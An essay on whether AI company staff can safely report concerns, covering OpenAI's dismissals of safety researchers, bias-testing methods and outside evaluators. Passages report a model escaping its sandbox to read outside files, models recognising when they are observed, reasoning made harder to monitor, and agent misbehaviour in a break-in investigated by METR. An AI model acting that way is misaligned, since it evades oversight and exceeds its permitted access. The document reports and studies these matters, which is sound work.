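Later in October, the Wall Street Journal published more details of the investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about Astra, a model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had reportedly exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

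The three deny being the source of the article and say it harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing. OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the Hugging Face incident, so some contact with Redwood was legitimate. But that permission wouldn't have covered the design of a new model, and OpenAI had reason to be nervous about secrets, because not long before the dismissals the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

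Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three or that it blames the way they handled information. But in its October statements, the company did not specify what information they had mishandled or which rules they had broken. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Dated copies of the policies would show who is right about this, though probably not whether dismissal was a fair penalty.

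On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They took a side on the main point in dispute by calling the three "apparent whistleblowers".

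Some employees will also remember that OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Two disputed cases don't prove that OpenAI uses leak inquiries to get rid of critics, but an employee who knows of both may well suspect it.

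### Why an unexplained dismissal deters other people

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her company punishes critics. She then learns that it has dismissed three outspoken colleagues without giving details. She would expect to hear such news in a given year with a probability of 30 percent if the company punishes critics, and 5 percent if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate that it punishes critics should rise to

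0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40 percent.

The company may have been entirely right to dismiss them. Her estimate is the same either way, because she can't see the reasons.

Now suppose that an awkward report has a one in ten chance of getting her fired if the company punishes critics, and no chance if it doesn't. If she values the job at 1,000 units, her expected loss from reporting was 10 units before the dismissals and is 40 units after them. If reporting is worth 25 units to her, she would have reported the fault in September but would keep quiet about it in October.

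An explanation she trusted could reverse this. If an independent reviewer confirmed that the three had leaked model designs, and she thinks any company would dismiss people for that, the news would no longer be evidence of how her company treats critics, and her estimate would return to 10 percent. She might still wonder whether the company enforces the rule only against people it dislikes, so she would also want to know what happened to colleagues who broke the same rule and had never criticised anybody.

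A dismissal can also make people unsure what the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". A researcher may be certain that she can tell METR that a model failed a test and that she can't send it the model's design, but less sure whether she can share the logs of the failed test. After a dismissal, she may decide not to share them, even if the policy allows it.

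Companies have some good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Doing so might expose the secrets the company was trying to protect, humiliate the people involved, or lead to a lawsuit. But a company can give dismissed staff its reasons in writing, which Korbak says OpenAI didn't do for him. It can also let an independent person read the file and publish a short conclusion.

It is unclear how far any fear at OpenAI extends to ordinary product testing. Nobody claims that the company dismissed the three for filing a bug report, and a tester who finds the assistant's jokes tiresome can see that her case is different. The phone checks are more worrying for anyone who uses a protected reporting channel, because using her own phone protects a tester less if the security team may ask her to unlock it.

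Most of the evidence that people at OpenAI have become quieter comes from the three, who write that their former colleagues are afraid to speak. They know those colleagues well, but they also have a stake in whether that is true. OpenAI could compare the safety concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals, but it would have to allow for changes in the amount of testing, because the House Democrats also wrote that the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

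### The survey that found 82 percent silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about safety concerns in internal meetings. The figure comes from Movchan Agency's own blog.

The question covered staying quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82 percent would therefore include someone who, for that reason, once let a colleague's optimistic accuracy figure pass in a sales meeting.

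Mousicos lists the main findings without giving a sample size or saying how the agency found its respondents, so the 82 percent could come from thousands of engineers at the leading developers or from a few dozen people who answered an advertisement. Who counted as an AI worker also matters, because a consultant who sets up chatbots for dentists and a researcher at Google DeepMind have different employers to fear.

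An assessor should give no weight to the figure or to the survey's other results, such as the 42 percent who said they had kept quiet for fear of being blacklisted in the industry. Even if a well-run survey found the same figure, it would not show that AI companies are worse than other employers, since 85 percent of the employees interviewed for the 2003 study of silence at work also remembered keeping quiet about something important.

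### Staff who speak openly

There is better evidence that many people at AI companies criticise their employers quite freely. Google employees, for example, mock the company's coding tool Jetski on an internal meme board. During Google's annual developer conference in May 2026, one posted a picture of the presentation captioned "I/O announces entirely new ways to slop", and more than 100 colleagues quickly approved. Another meme contrasted an AI that writes an operating system on stage with one that makes things up when the employee uses it. One employee told 404 Media that colleagues had shared between the high hundreds and thousands of such memes in the past year, with more whenever the company announced a product or updated a model.

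In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter on "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories at OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term.

In November Axios reported, based on more than 20 interviews, that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were divided over how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that some staff thought companies should stop training new models for now. A few had already spoken publicly under their own names. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Daniel Selsam,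 a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them.

So some staff in these workplaces are willing to criticise. But people can be outspoken on one subject and careful on another, and none of these examples closely resembles a tester filing an awkward report on her own.

Signing a letter with many others spreads the risk. If an executive picked one of the 394 OpenAI signatories at random to punish, each would have about a 0.25 percent chance of being chosen. In practice he would be more likely to single out the organisers or somebody he already disliked, but most signatories would still face much less risk than a tester who is the only person to report that the executive's favourite feature mocks religious users.

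The pacing letter was also about the whole industry and didn't accuse a particular colleague of doing bad work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later backed calls to slow down too. The signatories couldn't have counted on that in July, but employees of either company who repeat their view now are agreeing with their own chief executive.

Jokes about tools are safer for other reasons. Somebody who posts a meme can say it was only a joke, and a few hundred upvotes show that others agree. Google also says it welcomes criticism of its tools. Google staff have also mocked Sundar Pichai on the meme board, but he doesn't write most people's performance reviews. An engineer might post a joke about the chief executive and still hesitate to tell her own manager that his feature isn't ready.

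Whether staff feel safe speaking up also depends on the audience. Posting memes for colleagues was normal at Google, but passing them to a journalist was risky enough that 404 Media redrew them to protect its sources.

Hubinger's case is closer to that of one person making an awkward report, because he made an alarming statement about his employer's technology under his own name. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Colleagues who saw this may have concluded that people at Anthropic can safely give serious warnings. But Hubinger is a well-known senior researcher whose job is to think about such dangers, and a new employee who finds the assistant's personality irritating may not expect the same treatment.

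### What an assessor can check

To find out whether it is safe to report at a company, an assessor should start with what happened to people who reported concerns. The company would give the assessor a list of staff who raised an awkward concern in the past few years, with their later performance ratings, promotions and departures. The assessor would compare them with colleagues in similar jobs. Suppose 15 percent of the colleagues left within a year, but 10 of 40 reporters did. If reporters were no more likely to leave than their colleagues, 10 or more would still leave about 7 percent of the time, so the difference is a reason to look closer but not proof of retaliation. Some reporters may have left out of frustration, and others for more money at a rival company.

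To keep the reporters' names confidential, the outside recipient of their reports could make this comparison and give the assessor only the totals. A company that reports no retaliation complaints should also say how many awkward reports it received, because if it received none, nobody could have been punished for making one.

When a company says that it dismissed a critic for breaking a rule, the assessor can look at how it treated everyone who broke that rule. Suppose 12 people sent confidential files to outsiders over three years. The company dismissed the only two who had publicly criticised a launch and warned the other ten. If it had chosen two of the 12 at random, the chance of choosing those two would have been 1 in 66. The assessor should then check whether their breaches were more serious than the others, which would be an innocent explanation. A comparison like this, by somebody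 with access to the files, would help to resolve the dispute at OpenAI more than further public statements from either side.

Response times are easier to measure, but an average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose a company receives 20 reports in a quarter, answers 15 ordinary ones within a few days, and leaves five awkward ones open for months. If it averages only the closed reports, its response time will look excellent. The assessor should include the open reports, show the awkward ones separately, and count how many reporters got an answer before the launch they were worried about.

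The assessor should record what the company did about each report, as well as how long it took to answer. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, fear didn't stop the two employees from speaking up, but colleagues who heard the reply may have decided that doing so was futile.

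People who have left a company can often be more candid than those who still work there, so exit interviews are useful. An outsider should hold the interview, perhaps a few months after the person leaves, when they have settled into a new job. The interviewer could ask what the person decided not to report, what they thought would happen if they did, and whether they had seen it happen to anyone. Some people leave with a grudge, so the interviewer should ask for dates and documents where possible, and talk to some colleagues who stayed.

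Specific questions matter because a general complaint about culture can mean several things. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to have layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

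Robinson later said that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, in an interview that Simon (2026) introduces in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. A company can be careless without punishing anyone who points it out, so this remark alone doesn't show that staff were afraid to report concerns. An exit interviewer would have to ask him directly whether he had ever held back a concern, and why.

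Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, came closer to describing fear when he told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. But a company could discourage a researcher from publishing a criticism and still welcome it in a meeting, so an interviewer would need to ask separately about publishing criticism and raising it internally.

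Exit interviews are worth little if former staff have signed away their right to criticise the company. Such non-disparagement agreements caused a dispute at OpenAI in 2024, which thezvi covered in *OpenAI #8* along with Aschenbrenner's dismissal. That year, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff signed an open letter called "Right to Warn", which VentureBeat reported, asking AI companies to adopt four principles to protect whistleblowers and critics.

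The assessor should therefore read the company's standard employment contract, severance agreement and share plan to check whether any of them stop former employees from criticising a product or revealing that such a restriction exists. The assessor should also check whether anyone who refuses to sign loses money or shares they have already earned. Trade secrets need protection, but a company can protect them without forbidding former testers to criticise how the assistant behaved. If the contracts contain such a restriction, the company should waive it in writing for the interviews, and the assessor should speak to the former employees again once they have the waiver.

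## Testing awkward behaviour without waiting for volunteers

Exit interviews can reveal which faults testers kept to themselves, but usually only after the model has reached the public. A company can learn of such faults before launch by assigning someone to look for them. A tester who complains unprompted that the model is harsher on one party's voters may seem to be pushing her own politics. If her manager asked her to run 200 prompts about each party and fill in a spreadsheet, she is reporting the result of an assigned task.

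### Swapping the sides

In a paired test, a tester sends a model the same request twice, changing only the group, party or viewpoint, and compares the answers. Suppose she asks for a joke about hunters and the model declines. She may think the model is a little overcautious and move on. But if it then writes a joke about vegetarians, the refusal is much harder to defend, whatever she thinks of hunting.

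The method also works for subjects that are awkward inside the company. Testers can ask for a harsh review of their own assistant and of a rival's, or for a limerick about each company's chief executive. Swapping "white" and "Black" in ordinary requests would probably have exposed Gemini's refusals before launch, but testers would have found the problem with its images of popes only if someone had thought to request one.

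Models also give varying answers to identical prompts, so testers should send some prompts twice to see how much the answers differ by chance. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflict scenarios, scores control pairs as well as its main ones. Two of the Chinese Qwen3.5 models did about as well as others on the control pairs but much worse on the main pairs, so they seem more sensitive to which countries are involved. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of the main pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 percent.

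### From a prompt pair to a score

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* sets out a scoring rule that any company can copy. Take this pair, with invented answers and numbers:

- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the government should raise the minimum wage."
- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the government should not raise the minimum wage."

The model answers the first request with four paragraphs that cite two studies and tell a story about a cleaner. It answers the second with three bullet points and a warning that many economists disagree.

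Another AI model, called the grader, reads both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic uses the probability that the grader assigns to each verdict. A pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets at least 50 percent, so a pair with probabilities of 55, 5 and 40 percent for the three verdicts would fail.

The grader also rates each answer from 1 to 5 for hedging, and Anthropic adds the probabilities of a 4 and a 5. If the total is 10 percent for the first essay and 70 percent for the second, the pair averages 40 percent, which is below the cut-off, so it doesn't count as hedged. Anthropic scores refusals the same way.

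The average doesn't show that the model hedged only one side of this pair. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's rubric to prompts in different languages, keeps this information by subtracting the score for the "pro" answer from the score for the "con" answer. With the probabilities above, the difference is 60 points.

The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so it also doesn't show which side the model favours. A model that scores 94 percent on 1,350 pairs fails 81 of them. The score is the same whether the model favoured the left in 41 of those and the right in 40, which is slight inconsistency, or favoured the left in 75, which is bias. The company should therefore publish how many failures favoured each side along with the score.

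### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for six models. The 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics from American politics and nine kinds of task, including essays, funny stories and requests to evaluate evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

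The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Anthropic tested the Claude models with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, including its own, though it gave two competitors higher scores than itself.

Anthropic has kept using the test. According to its *System Card* (September 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from funny stories with a political message and from requests to persuade the user. The newer model also refused less often, in 2.1 percent of cases, down from 5.1. A Claude model again did the grading.

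OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different method, which scores one answer at a time. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and two emotionally charged ones. On immigration, for example, they range from a question about what role the border plays to one that says the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then looks for five faults:

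- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

The bias score runs from 0 to 1. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. That could be a real asymmetry in the models, or OpenAI may have written more heated liberal questions, since the two sets don't mirror each other word for word.

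OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and spreadsheets, so if one answer in 100 touches on politics, up to 1 percent of the political answers could show such signs.

For some faults, scoring answers one at a time works better than scoring them in pairs. A model that volunteers its opinion on abortion is at fault regardless of what it would have told someone on the other side. Other faults are visible only in comparison. One caveat in an essay for gun control looks like courtesy, and a reader would suspect bias only after seeing six caveats in the essay against it.

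### Independent tests

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this subtler kind of bias. The researchers, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, drew up 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles for left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and had models argue for and against each subject. One leading model listed Christianity's harms at length when asked to criticise it, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and distinguished the religion from extremists.

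Their test has two scores. One measures whether the tone is consistent across a pair, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, and the other measures how helpful the answers are. A model could get a good tone score by being equally evasive about everything, or a good helpfulness score by swallowing whatever slant the user brings, so it needs to do well on both. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public prompts:

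| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | Consistent tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after their training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The tone scores are averages of a three-point grade, so a score of 38 percent doesn't mean 38 percent of the pairs were balanced. Even so, a launch team that had seen only GPT-5.5's 90 percent would have thought the question was settled. The grader was GPT-5.5 itself, but Phan and colleagues found that other graders ranked the models in the same order.

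They also gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions to be even-handed. The tone became more consistent, but the answers became less helpful at about the same rate. A company that reports only the tone score could present this as a clear success.

People can also judge the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. These findings are consistent with the high scores on Anthropic's test, because a model could write equally good essays for both sides when asked and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

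Who is asking matters too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves. Across 30,990 responses, the models partly adapted to whoever seemed to be asking. A questionnaire that sounds like an academic audit may therefore measure how a model talks to academics. A test team can allow for this by running its pairs several times with different kinds of user, such as a pastor, a union organiser and somebody who reveals nothing.

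### Who writes the test

Testers need less courage to run a paired test, but its designer still has to make awkward decisions about which topics to include. The tests by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues both concentrate on American or Western politics, so a model could pass either and still be insulting about caste in India. If the company's most sensitive subject is its own safety policy, the designer may leave it out for the same reasons a tester would have kept quiet about it.

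The designer also has to decide which requests deserve equal treatment. Requests about Obama and Reagan are a reasonable pair. "Argue that the earth is warming" and "argue that the earth is not warming" match grammatically, but a model that answers both similarly might be inventing evidence. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Two people with different politics could therefore write competent tests that give conflicting results for the same model.

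If Anthropic had set the pass mark at 95 percent, Mythos 5 would have missed it by one or two pairs out of 1,350, and an executive in a hurry would have been tempted to lower it to 94. The company should write down the pass mark, and who may change it, before anyone sees a result. It should also list failures that block a launch by themselves, because a model could score 98 percent and still joke about a massacre in the remaining 2 percent.

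The grader can share the bias it is supposed to find. If it learned that one side's arguments are more respectable, it may mistake a thin essay against that side for a fair summary of a weak case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which used one Claude model to produce training targets and another to grade the results, warns that a grader may favour a related model's style.

Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. This sounds better than it is, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who usually answer "similarly helpful" will often agree by accident. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

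κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.55, which implies that the graders would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance. They achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond that.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people differ, whereas Claude failed it. The biggest gap was for Llama 4, so its poor score depends partly on the choice of grader. Grok's results are even harder to compare, because the model, the grader and perhaps the settings all changed between tests. Grok 4 scored 96 percent when Anthropic tested it and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent when Phan and colleagues did, but these two scores don't establish that Grok became less fair.

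Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. A company can check for this by having people with different politics judge a sample of perhaps 200 pairs without seeing the grader's verdicts. It should report each group's results separately, because if conservative judges call 30 percent of the pairs unfair and liberal judges 4 percent, an average of 17 percent describes neither group's view. Human judges won't settle every case, since in a similar exercise at Anthropic they agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time.

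### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Someone still has to find the faults that no list of prompts covers. One traditional approach is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the launch whatever she privately thinks. Everyone knows that objecting is her job, which protects her but also gives colleagues an excuse to ignore her.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers found that groups facing a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups facing someone assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter did better even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, reported a related experiment in which people who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more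 arguments for what they already thought.

This may be because a role-player can't be persuaded and has nothing to lose, so her listeners treat the discussion as a performance. A colleague who risks her standing to say that the model is cruel makes them wonder what she has seen. But these were laboratory groups with no product to launch and no manager in the room. In a company, a devil's advocate will at least speak, while sincere dissenters may stay silent.

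The experiments also measured how well people thought after hearing an argument, while a test team mostly needs evidence. If an assigned critic finds a prompt that makes the assistant sneer at Catholics, an engineer can run the prompt to check, so it doesn't matter whether she is Catholic or sincere. The company should therefore ask her for ten bad conversations rather than an argument. She is more likely to struggle with knowing where to look. Someone pretending to be a conservative farmer will test what she imagines annoys conservative farmers, which may be guns, while a real one would ask about inheritance tax and notice that the answer treats leaving the farm to his children as a tax loophole.

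This is a good reason to recruit testers who differ from the staff in politics, country and job. Choosing a panel at random from the workforce won't achieve this. If 12 percent of employees hold a view that would help them recognise a certain fault, a random panel of ten has a 28 percent chance of including none of them and a 66 percent chance of including at most one. People also tend to keep quiet when they are the only dissenter, so it is better to have two or three.

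An employer shouldn't ask its staff how they vote to fill a test panel. It can invite volunteers for a panel on a stated subject, or hire outsiders through a survey firm that already knows their politics and passes on only the totals. Country and occupation are easier to ask about and sometimes more useful. A nurse in Manila may notice that the assistant's medical advice assumes American insurance, which a politically balanced panel of Californian engineers would miss.

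Each tester should work alone before any discussion, or the panel may adopt the opinion of its most confident member. A company also should not treat one tester as the spokesperson for everyone like her. If a Turkish tester likes the answers about Turkey, other Turkish people may still disagree with her.

### Contracted testers and early-access users

Testers from outside the company don't get performance reviews from it and usually aren't friends with anyone who built the feature, but they can still have reasons to be polite. Suppose a testing firm earns $50,000 for each round and hopes for four more. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the firm $40,000 in expected income. A company that wants honest reports can commit to all five rounds in advance and pay for each one before it sees the findings. It should also let the firm choose some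 of the prompts, because a contractor who tests only the launch team's prompts will miss the problems that team overlooked.

Early-access users bring their own work, so they run into faults that nobody would write a test for, but a small group can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 500, a group of 200 has a 33 percent chance of including someone who encounters it, while a group of 2,000 has a 98 percent chance. People who apply for early access also tend to like the product, and may think they will lose their place if they complain. A company can reduce this worry by setting the end date of each person's access in advance and by inviting some people who stopped using the product.

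Outside testers sometimes find things that embarrass a developer. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic published the incident in the system card and rated it low severity. According to the card, most of the model's evaluations ran in-house, so outside testing supplemented the company's own.

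### What independent evaluators depend on

Independent evaluators investigate the most serious questions, and their terms of access affect how much weight their conclusions deserve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face break-in, is unusually open about these terms. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data.

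OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed beforehand that METR could describe the scope and terms. METR states that it mentioned every important redaction. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report.

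METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR admits in a footnote that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Fear of losing future access can thus affect an evaluator much as fear of a bad review affects an employee. Evaluators also rely on insiders to answer their questions, and OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact about a month after the report came out, for reasons he disputes.

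For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even though the report contained no false statements.

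Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and after its comments the researchers changed only minor wording and improved one method. A veto does damage even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators write 20 reviews, five of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public sees two critical reviews out of 17 and concludes that evaluators find serious problems 12 percent of the time instead of 25. Announcing each review when it starts would let outsiders count the missing ones.

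The terms have since improved. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact text, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

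Critics doubt that any of this amounts to independence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, on the model of bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

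The comparison with auditors is fair about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR's record on candour is better than the criticism suggests. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, and METR published that finding while hoping to work with the company again. Social ties may do more harm earlier, when evaluators decide which questions to ask, because nobody outside can check a question that an evaluator thought too rude to raise.

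These evaluators study catastrophic risks, so they won't report that an assistant preaches or tells dull jokes. But a company can apply the same terms to tests for these smaller problems. It could let a contracted panel publish its score on a paired test, say whether the company removed anything, and list the questions that were out of scope.

None of these methods forces an executive to act on a finding. Agreeing on a pass mark in advance and publishing the findings both help, because they leave a record that somebody has to explain.

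| Method | Unnoticed faults | Unsaid faults | Unheeded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Finds them if the subject is on the list | Helps a lot, because someone must hand in the score | Helps if a pass mark is fixed beforehand |
| Devil's advocate | Helps a little, since she has to imagine what would bother others | Helps, because objecting is her job | Colleagues may discount what she says |
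| Testers who really disagree | Helps a lot | Helps only if they feel safe or have company | Their sincerity may persuade people |
| Contracted testers | Helps if they choose some of the prompts | Helps if their next contract is secure | Little effect unless they can publish |
| Early-access users | Helps with faults in everyday work | Helps if complaints can't cost them access | Little effect until they complain in public |
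| Independent evaluators | Helps within the agreed scope | Helps if the company can't veto the report | Publication adds pressure, but they can't stop a launch |
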